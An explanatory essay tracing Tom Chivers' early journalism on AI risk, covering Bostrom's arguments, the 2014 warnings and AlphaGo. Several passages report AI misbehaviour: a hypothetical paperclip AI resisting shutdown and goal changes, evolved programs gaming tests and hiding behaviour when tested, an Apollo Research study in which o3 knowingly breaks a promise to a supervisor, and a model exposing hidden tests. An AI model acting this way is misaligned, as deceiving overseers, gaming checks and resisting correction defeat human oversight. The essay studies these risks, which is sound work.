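# Tom Chivers' early writing on AI and the rationalists at the Telegraph and BuzzFeed, 2014 to 2018

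## Chivers and the public argument about AI in 2014

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), is about the risk that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and about the rationalists, a loose community of people who study how to reason better, many of whom worry about that risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review: 'The AI Does Not Hate You' by Tom Chivers* (2019), called it the first book-length examination of the community. Chivers says the book grew out of a 2014 review for the Telegraph and a 2016 article for BuzzFeed. In those pieces, he first explained the argument about AI to general readers, several years before most newspapers covered it regularly.

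Chivers came to AI from philosophy rather than computing. His contributor biography on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, *Tom Chivers*, lists a first-class degree in philosophy from the University of Liverpool and a master's from the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. He worked at the Daily Telegraph from 2007 to 2014. His jobs there included assistant comment editor, according to *Tom Chivers*, The Sacred's notes to a podcast interview he gave while writing his book. He was the science writer at BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018, and then went freelance.

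Aaronson thought the philosophy had been crucial. He thought Chivers asked whether the rationalists' ideas were true, while most outsiders who wrote about them asked how odd or offensive the ideas were. Aaronson is a sympathetic source, since the book describes him as a member of the community and he writes that he had drawn much closer to it in the preceding few years. But his point is useful for reading the early pieces, because in 2014 the press printed plenty of alarming quotations about AI and little discussion of whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

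### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the rationalists

Much of that reasoning came from two writers. Nick Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford University. Raw Story's *Elon Musk increasingly probable that artificial intelligence will be more dangerous than nukes* (2014) noted that he was also the founding director of two research groups there, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Program on the Impacts of Future Technology. He studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, he urged people to prepare for superintelligence, a machine mind far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A Financial Times feature on the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the book reached the New York Times bestseller list and that Bill Gates, the co-founder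 of Microsoft, strongly recommended it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, had been making a related case for longer. In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer credits him with outlining, in a paper for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, how an AI catastrophe might unfold. Chivers took his own book's title from a line of Yudkowsky's, which Aaronson quotes. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love people but could find another use for their atoms. His concern was that a very capable but indifferent machine could destroy people as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own, much as people have destroyed other species without malice. To prevent this, an AI would need goals that match what people want, and not only what they literally specified. Researchers call the difficulty of giving it such goals the alignment problem.

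The rationalist community formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing. The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right* traces it to email discussion groups of the late 1990s. Their members included transhumanists, who hoped to become immortal or upload minds onto computers, and singularitarians, who expected AI to bring about a glorious future. Some of these enthusiasts later became the people who feared AI most. The community went on to gather around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts on reasoning, minds and AI, and around the website LessWrong. From 2013, many members also read Slate Star Codex, the blog of a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander.

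Outsiders often found the group strange. Aaronson had kept some distance because he was put off by what he saw as its "cultier aspects", and he had regarded AI risk as a distraction from climate change. He lists several reasons for becoming more sympathetic. Machine learning had progressed rapidly, and people working on AI risk had begun to publish technical papers that interested him. He also admired Alexander's doubting, data-heavy essays and valued the support that rationalists had given him during an online quarrel. Only the first two reasons bear on whether the community was right about AI, and even in 2019 Aaronson said he did not know whether the risk was worth worrying about. His uncertainty reflects how unsettled the question still was among informed people five years after the warnings that made it famous.

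### The warnings of 2014

Four public statements carried the subject beyond these small circles in 2014. The first was an article in the Independent, a British newspaper, titled *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was published in May, according to an Independent news report from later that year, *Stephen Hawking: AI could be the end of humanity*. The article was prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

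The four argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing in more advanced ways than the human brain does, so machines could in principle surpass people. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design. They credited the idea of this runaway process to Irving Good, who had described it in 1965. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

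The argument establishes that physics permits a superhuman machine, but not how hard one would be to build, and each improvement a machine made to itself might be harder than the last. The possibility was enough for the four scientists, because their complaint was that the problem was being neglected. They imagined an alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. They said that little serious research on the problem existed outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named four: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky co-founded) and the Future of Life Institute.

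Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, reached a much larger audience in August with two posts on Twitter, both reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). One recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system, so the fear was that humanity's role would be to start up its successor. Pasick's copies are dated 3 August and other reports give 2 August, probably because of time zones.

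Musk went further on 24 October, when he took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on aeronautics. Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* reported his guess that AI was the biggest existential threat people faced. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. In a remark that drew less attention, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at both national and international level, "to make sure that we don't do something very foolish".

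Musk had also joined the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. He had explained in June that he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

Stephen Hawking gave the last and starkest warning on 2 December. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and he was presenting a new communication system that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. When an interviewer asked about the basic AI inside it, he replied that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking thought the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful, but he worried that a machine that could match or surpass people would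 "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back.

Hawking was describing Good's runaway process, with a comparison to evolution added. The comparison is loose, since people also extend their abilities through education and tools, which work far faster than evolution. Hawking also didn't say why a machine that had surpassed people would harm them, only that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

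These four statements were not four independent judgments. Hawking took part in two of them and Musk made the other two. Musk's August post recommended Bostrom's book, and by October he had been on the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge centre that the Independent article praised, for several months, as CSER pointed out. Tegmark had set up another of the institutes on the article's list. A small network of people had been reading one another's work, and in 2014 its most famous members began to talk to the press. The number of famous names therefore added less evidence than the headlines implied, though this has no bearing on whether they were right.

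### The replies

Specialists answered Hawking within days. The fullest reply was *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, by an AI expert who served on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He had heard such predictions before from a former boss, the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick. In 1997 Warwick forecast that robots with the brain power of an insect would be followed by robots with that of a cat, and soon afterwards by machines that would subjugate people. The expert accepted that a runaway process would follow if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, but he denied that any program could, and gave three reasons.

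One reason was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding them. Another, which the expert called Dancing with Pixies, was that if running a program were enough to make a robot conscious, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. He argued that anyone who finds that absurd should reject conscious machines too. The third came from the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians arrive at some of their proofs by an insight that no computation can reproduce.

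Hawking's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and these positions in the philosophy of mind, though serious, mostly don't address it. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the program in the room gives the right answers. A machine could likewise outwit people in markets or in war without understanding or feeling anything in the philosophers' sense. Penrose's argument does concern ability, but even if it is sound, it shows a limit on only one kind of mathematical reasoning, which a machine may not need to become dangerous. The expert did agree that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but he expected the threat to come from stupidity. If armies set badly designed autonomous weapons against each other, the weapons could escalate a conflict to catastrophe.

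*Artificial intelligence: Hawking's fears stir debate* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted several other critics who objected on different grounds. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and moral philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that a technology would develop separately from humans. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades away and would certainly not arrive in his lifetime, because robots coped badly with messy surroundings and lacked common sense. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, said the biggest barrier was motivation, because evolution has given people a drive to survive that would be very difficult to build into a machine.

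Ganascia's objection was fair as a description of 2014. Nobody had data on superhuman machines, and the warnings rested on reasoning about what such machines would be like. Cohn's objection was a forecast, and it did not contradict Hawking, who had given the BBC no date. Bostrom told the same reporters that the threat was not immediate, but he still expected machines to surpass people eventually, with "significant existential risks". Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests a reply to Tucker. A machine can do harm without a human-like drive to survive if it pursues some goal without regard for people.

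Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, came closest to arguing on Hawking's terms. He told the BBC that full AI would probably arrive within the next few decades. He expected it to be a force for good and people to stay in charge of it "for a decently long time", but he conceded that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. He therefore disagreed with Hawking less than the BBC's contrast between the two men suggests. Other critics questioned the size of the risk rather than whether or when such AI would arrive. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom, and who did not want to criticise him publicly, told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the ten greatest existential threats.

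Chivers' surviving accounts of his early work on AI centre on two pieces, his review of Bostrom's book and his article about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The news coverage of 2014 left a reviewer of the book plenty to explain. The AFP report opened with HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, and Musk had told his audience at MIT that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he was imagining. Readers of such stories learned that some very famous people were frightened, but much less about why a machine that nobody had designed to be hostile might still be dangerous. That was the subject of Bostrom's book, which Musk had told people to read.

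## The 2014 Telegraph review of Superintelligence

Chivers had never considered the risk from AI before he read Bostrom's book, which he reviewed for the Telegraph while he worked there. He gave his fullest account of the review to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022). He told Greenberg that the book came out in "about 2013 or something", and in another interview he put the review at around 2014. The later date is right, because the book reached British shops in July 2014, according to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article for the Chronicle of Higher Education. A post on the link-sharing site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, lists a Telegraph review next to Chen's article, which the poster called new. Chen's article is dated 11 September, so Chivers' review was probably out by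 about then.

Chivers told Greenberg that he thought he was unusual among reviewers in understanding that Bostrom was writing about the alignment problem. The reasoning behind that problem takes several steps, and a reviewer who missed one could easily think the book was about evil robots.

### The argument of the book

Bostrom had already published the central steps of the argument in a philosophy journal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The definition covers how well an agent reaches its goals, whatever they are, but not its wisdom, kindness or good sense.

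From this he drew the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible mind. One mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another only about making paperclips. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal Futures, Brundage (2015) gave the example of a mind as clever as Einstein's that wants to spend its life counting blades of grass, which would be very implausible in a person but involves no contradiction.

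Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine might not do what is good, though many readers will expect it to work out what that is and act on it. His first argument came from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, a machine could know that people value their lives and have no inclination to spare them. Bostrom did not need Hume to be right, though. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might plan superbly without forming those beliefs, or have other desires strong enough to override them. Some philosophers would call such a machine irrational. Bostrom did not dispute the label, because he was asking what a machine could do, and an irrational machine in this sense could still be very powerful.

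The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Someone could accept it and still expect machines built by people, for people, to mostly have decent goals. Bostrom doubted this because he thought a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. That is a separate claim about engineering, which the thesis doesn't establish.

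Bostrom argued that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It explains why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would do harm. Chivers has explained the danger with Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that manages a paperclip factory and has the task of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI can make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will also make more if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. More metal, energy and computing power would help too. If the AI is capable enough, it might end up covering the earth in paperclips without hating anyone or disobeying its instructions.

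Giving the machine a kinder instruction can also go wrong. Brundage compared a superintelligence to a genie that does what we asked, not what we wished we had asked. He quoted an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Chivers also uses a real case in his book. In his telling, researchers evolved programs to play noughts and crosses against each other, and one began to play moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponents crashed trying to model a board that size, so it won by default. The story appears with slightly different details in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by generating many variants, keeping the best scorers and varying those again. It happened in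 a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched through possible moves in the conventional way, but one was an evolved neural network. Its way of encoding moves let it choose squares extremely far away, and the variants that did so right away won many games. The other programs expanded their stored representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

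The network did not know that it was cheating, or that it had opponents. The students wanted a program that played well, but the contest rewarded winning, and the evolutionary process produced one that won without playing well. The same collection includes a program meant to repair faulty sorting software. It made the software return an empty list every time, because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order.

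These cases are good evidence that the problem is real and ordinary, but weaker evidence of catastrophe. Once the researchers had noticed a trick, they could usually stop it by changing the scoring rule, repairing the simulator or altering the test. Bostrom argues that such remedies might fail against a superintelligence, which would have a reason to protect its goal from correction. The researcher Charles Ofria saw a hint of this when he tried to remove any digital organism whose mutations made it copy itself faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment, and the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. Ofria eventually found a fix, but he was dealing with very simple programs.

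Bostrom's argument also required the machine to become powerful before people could correct it, and for this he relied on Good's runaway process. He modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort going into improving the machine ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Growth could become very fast unless the difficulty rises as quickly as the effort. Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that this was possible but had not settled whether it would happen. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single project could improve all of it much faster than the rest of the world. He also cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that machines might hit a wall of growing complexity. These objections concern the speed and scale of the danger, not the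 points about goals. A badly chosen goal could do damage even if the machine never took over the world.

### Knowing and caring

Greenberg put a different objection to Chivers in 2022. He said many people's gut reaction is that such a clever machine would just know not to destroy the world to make a cup of tea. He suggested that nerds instead imagine a superintelligence as the most extreme nerd possible, unable to infer anything beyond the literal meaning of its instructions.

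Chivers replied that the machine might be able to know what people had wanted, "but we haven't told it to care". This is the orthogonality thesis in plain words, and a good answer. A superintelligence that could outwit people would need to understand them well, and Bostrom's paperclip-maker could predict exactly how horrified its owners would be. That leaves the question of whether engineers can make a machine care, on which neither man had much evidence in 2022.

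AI companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model trained this way comes to pursue high scores instead of what its users or developers want, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually produces the same behaviour as trying to do what users or developers want.

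The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two aims against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but had to break that promise to complete its coding task.

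The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the figures for OpenAI's o3 model. Late in a training run, the copy that had learned the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's rate before it had seen any of the documents was close to 87%, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty had made little difference to its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from lying. In one transcript, the model recalled the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is always a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and planned to make the promise and break it. It wrote "This is explicit deception" and went ahead with the plan.

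This comes close to demonstrating what Chivers said about knowing and caring, but the versions of o3 in the experiment had not had safety training, the researchers had implanted the beliefs artificially, and they picked the transcript because it was striking. The experiment also doesn't show how often publicly released models behave like this. Højmark and colleagues point to a related finding about a public model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught it submitting code designed to expose the hidden tests for its task. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that type of evaluation.

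Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues the goal its makers gave it, but nobody told o3 to put the grader first. It seems to have learned to do that in training. Chivers' reply may therefore understate the difficulty, since developers can tell a model what to care about and still train it to care about something else.

### Skynet and the other reviewers

Chivers complained to Greenberg that many reviewers had missed the point about goals and made jokes about Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. He said a lot of the reviews came with pictures of the Terminator. He had "a horrible feeling" that his own did too, but said this wasn't his fault.

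Examples of what he disliked are easy to find. The MetaFilter post introduced the book as support for "your fears of Skynet". In *Superintelligence by Nick Bostrom (Oxford University Press, 2013)*, a round-up of reviews in The Philosophers' Magazine, the writer wished for laser eyes to fight the super-computers. In January 2015 the student magazine Yale Scientific illustrated its *Book Review: Superintelligence* with a picture of HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a caption suggesting that HAL's "treachery" might be a glimpse of how real superintelligence would behave. The reviewer called the book a collection of "outlandish hypotheticals" and never mentioned the problem of specifying goals. The caption had some basis, since Bostrom's book does warn of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. But Bostrom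 traced that danger to the machine's goal, and a reader who doesn't know his argument about goals will probably attribute it to malice.

Other writers did better. In *Superintelligence – Nick Bostrom*, a July 2014 review of the book for a popular science website, Brian Clegg left out the Terminator and asked what people would tell a superintelligent machine to do and how they would motivate it. But he also worried about an AI "subverting the tasks we give it to its own ends", which is closer to rebellion than to the paperclip machine's excessive obedience. Chen got it exactly right when she opened her article by contrasting an evil robot overlord with a superintelligence "that just wants more paper clips".

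Brundage agreed with Chivers that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common in the media, but he was complaining about a different mistake, made in opinion pieces that pointed to the weaknesses of existing AI as if Bostrom had said the danger was close. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, observed that both sides of the argument had been caricatured, with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it. Chivers was therefore right about the general tone, though he probably flattered himself a little about how few people had understood.

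In 2016 a blogger reviewing the book quoted Chivers' description of it as "a damned hard read", called the comment "doltish" and said the book was not hard to read. The blogger did concede that the later chapters were longer and more complex, and that a reader in a hurry could skim them. Most of the other evidence supports Chivers. Clegg thought the book read more like a textbook after the first handful of chapters, and Wilson (2017), reviewing it for the journal Information Research, found it "an interesting, if difficult, read". *Book review: Superintelligence*, by the writer Calum Chace, quotes Bostrom's own admission that he had tried to make the book easy to read and had not quite succeeded. The difficulty may also help to explain the jokes. Bostrom set out the argument about goals in the middle of the book, well past the chapters that Clegg recommended to everyone.

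### Paul Crowley's email

The reaction to the review that mattered most to Chivers' career was an email from Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google. As Chivers remembers it, Crowley told him that he had got the point and that the piece was "not dreadful". Greenberg joked that this was high praise, and it was, coming from a community wary of journalists. Chivers is the only source for the story, and his accounts differ. He named only Crowley to Greenberg, but said in another interview that "some rationalists" had emailed him.

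Crowley suggested some things to read. Chivers thinks he had probably already come across Yudkowsky's essay "Zombies! Zombies?", which attacks an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers held that one can coherently imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no inner experience, and concluded that consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky objected that the zombie would still talk about its consciousness and write philosophy papers about it, so on Chalmers' view consciousness would play no part in what people say about it. Chivers found the essay "robustly common sense".

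Chivers moved on to Slate Star Codex, and by about 2015 he was reading the Sequences. He liked how Yudkowsky started from ideas that were not very controversial and followed them wherever they led, which he compared to pulling a thread on a jumper until it unravels. To explain why AI was a problem, Yudkowsky first had to explain what intelligence was and how a machine's might differ from a person's, and he ended up building an entire worldview. Chivers has a philosophy degree, so it is not surprising that this appealed to him. But everything he lists from these years came from people who took the risk seriously, and he mentions no comparable reading by sceptics.

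By early 2016 Chivers had left the Telegraph for BuzzFeed. He had finished the Sequences and was at what he calls "peak obsession", working through the whole back catalogue of Slate Star Codex. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol that March.

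## The 2016 BuzzFeed article on AlphaGo

Chivers wrote about AlphaGo for BuzzFeed in 2016, and the article led a literary agent to suggest a book. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* lists more than a hundred newspaper, magazine and broadcast items about the program, most of them British but none from BuzzFeed. It also cites an estimate by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that there were 35,000 stories in all. The evidence for what Chivers argued in the article is his own recollection in two interviews several years later.

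In the fuller account, on Clearer Thinking, Chivers said he had tried to explain why the match was fascinating. Much of the article presented AlphaGo's win as a sign that AI was making real progress towards generality, the ability to handle many kinds of task instead of one. He got this idea from Yudkowsky. Whether it was right depends on what had made Go difficult and how AlphaGo overcame that.

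### How AlphaGo played

A computer can play a board game by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, then judging the positions it reaches. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997. Both steps are harder in Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, puts the number of possible move sequences at about 35 to the power of 80 for chess and 250 to the power of 150 for Go. These numbers have 124 and 360 digits, respectively.

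Positions are also harder to judge in Go than in chess. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, but every stone in Go is the same, and its value depends on the pattern around it. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that people play the game mainly through "intuition and feel", which programmers had no good way to write down as rules.

AlphaGo used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The policy network gave each possible move in a position a probability, so that the program could concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimated who would win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore many lines of play. It favoured moves that the policy network rated highly, and it scored the positions it reached partly with the value network and partly by finishing the game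 with fast, rough moves. It returned most often to the lines that scored well, and AlphaGo played the move that the search had explored most.

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. Its training set held 160,000 human games with 29 million positions, according to a commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a LessWrong discussion. Versions of AlphaGo then played each other more than a million times, and the training made moves from won games more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* includes a reaction from an expert who pointed out that AlphaGo examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and that nobody had handcrafted its way of judging them.

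In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result the following January, and it astonished people who knew the field. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one grade a year and might, at that rate, beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book came out.

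Bostrom had only extrapolated from a trend. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) quotes him calling the technology "very much continuous" with several years of previous work. Neural networks were already good at recognising images, and DeepMind had found a way to apply them to Go.

By March a win over Lee would no longer be a great surprise, and forecasters on two prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance. But Lee had won 18 world titles and was much stronger than Fan Hui. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers found AlphaGo had put the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, lost the game, and said AlphaGo was surely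 creative.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook post after the second game and published it while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute reprinted it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). The games had looked even, or slightly in Lee's favour, to professional players before seeming to turn. Yudkowsky suspected that they had never been even. AlphaGo's training had rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. It therefore had no need to build up a visible lead in territory for safety, as a person does, and its chance of winning could rise steadily while the board still looked balanced.

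He thought this illustrated the problem with goals that Bostrom had described. People had assumed that a very strong player would take territory early, but territory was not part of AlphaGo's goal, and the best way to reach that goal turned out not to include taking it early.

Yudkowsky also argued that if a strong human player thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, the human is most likely wrong. He compared people who thought they had spotted AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. He advised readers to imagine a clever paperclip-making AI as a time machine that always produces whatever action will lead to the most paperclips, and to stop looking for habits or weaknesses in it.

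People might not recognise a better plan when they saw it. Yudkowsky imagined showing a diagram of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wanted to cool a house. They would reject it as stupid because they didn't know how pressure and heat are related. People completely understand Go's simple rules, yet professionals could not see the point of some of AlphaGo's moves. He expected a superintelligence to have far more room for such surprises in the real world.

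He was more careful with the most frightening comparison, between AlphaGo and an AI that hides its strength, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. AlphaGo's opponents had also realized late that they were losing, but Yudkowsky called the resemblance accidental. AlphaGo probably had no model of people and played as if it faced a copy of itself.

The rest of the post was about speed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about the outcome of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first inhabitant to overpopulation in the five months between the two matches. The program had improved in that time. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes the version that beat Fan Hui as rather human in style and prone to mistakes. Yudkowsky also said the result supported his side of an old argument with Robin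 Hanson, because DeepMind had overtaken every other Go program while borrowing little from them, using technology similar to its earlier system for learning dozens of Atari games. That is a fair point about Go, but Hanson doubted that one project would get ahead at everything at once.

Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that he had not expected the loss and that it had "at least partially invalidated" the post. Some of AlphaGo's odd moves had been brilliant, but others were bad. He called the program "superhuman with bugs" and conceded that machines might remain better than people in some ways but still beatable for longer than he had thought.

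The note was honest, and it undercuts much of the argument about prediction. If some of the strange moves are errors, a human who thinks AlphaGo has blundered may be right. The point about goals still holds, because it depends only on what DeepMind trained the program to do. Strong Go programs also kept serious flaws for longer than Yudkowsky's comparison with chess suggested. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat one of the best programs in 14 of 15 games, using a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to look for one.

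### What Chivers took from it

Chivers remembers a different argument. He told Greenberg that Yudkowsky had written "a really interesting thing on Facebook" about Go being a far better test of generality than chess, because it needs intuition and a program cannot master it by rote or brute-force calculation. The post about the match hardly mentions this argument, which is much closer to an earlier Facebook post, Yudkowsky's 27 January response to the win over Fan Hui.

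In January he had said that AlphaGo's victory, unlike Deep Blue's, was a sign that advanced AI might be close. People learn Go intuitively, and their brains can apply the same kind of learning to many other things. If neural networks could learn Go in a similar way, he reasoned, human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought, and existing methods might be touching its foundations. He did not say that AlphaGo's own method would lead to superintelligence.

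Chivers may have had both posts in mind, or may have been remembering a conversation. In the other interview, he said he spoke to Yudkowsky for the article about whether the win was a step towards superintelligence. He told Greenberg only about the Facebook post. Both accounts can be true, and in both the article's main idea came from Yudkowsky.

### Narrow or general

Some of Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong disagreed with him. One said his January argument proved too much, because someone could have said the same when computers first beat professionals at draughts or chess, which people play with the same brains they use for Go. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, which no neural network could then do without a lot of engineering for each task. Another commenter replied that similar networks had now mastered both vision and Go,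 so superhuman performance at almost everything was getting close.

The computer scientist Michael Littman argued against alarm to a wider audience. In *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, Littman (2016) argued that machines will probably beat people at any well-defined task, because a specialised tool leaves out abilities it doesn't need. A hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe but is worse at cutting wood. He saw AlphaGo as another such tool, and thought human intelligence would keep its value by continually redefining its purposes. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Kaufman reports that Littman thought people would probably build machines as clever as themselves eventually, but that this was very far off.

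Stuart Russell, who had helped write the 2014 article in the Independent, agreed that the design contained nothing radically new, but drew a different conclusion. In Conn's *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (2016), he explained that many researchers had expected a successful Go program to need a new technique for dividing the board into parts and analysing each one, as people do. He had hoped for this himself, since an AI would probably need something similar to deal with the real world. AlphaGo won without such a technique. Its win was therefore less informative about real-world ability than he would have liked, but it suggested that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". He added that he was glad the score had not been 5–0. In The Next Web's *AlphaGo's victory means the world is about to change* (2016), he also said that such unexpectedly fast progress made the long-term outcome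 of AI a more urgent question.

Littman was right about AlphaGo. In November 2026, when AI for mathematics was in the news, Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, described AlphaGo as an earlier and narrower kind of system. She describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end. A program can therefore play itself a million times with a clear winner each time, which is not true of most things people do.

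His case for specialised tools has held up less well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, and a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a novel. They can also learn a new task from one or two examples in a prompt, which is close to what the LessWrong commenter said neural networks could not do.

Language models got this breadth by learning to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, without the self-play and tree search used to train AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning comes later, often on problems in mathematics or programming whose solutions a computer can check. This second stage resembles AlphaGo's training and has made the models much better at such problems, but it builds on wide knowledge they already have.

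Human examples also matter more for language models than they did for AlphaGo. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. It started with only the rules and random play, and it became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Nobody has made a general-purpose language model without human writing.

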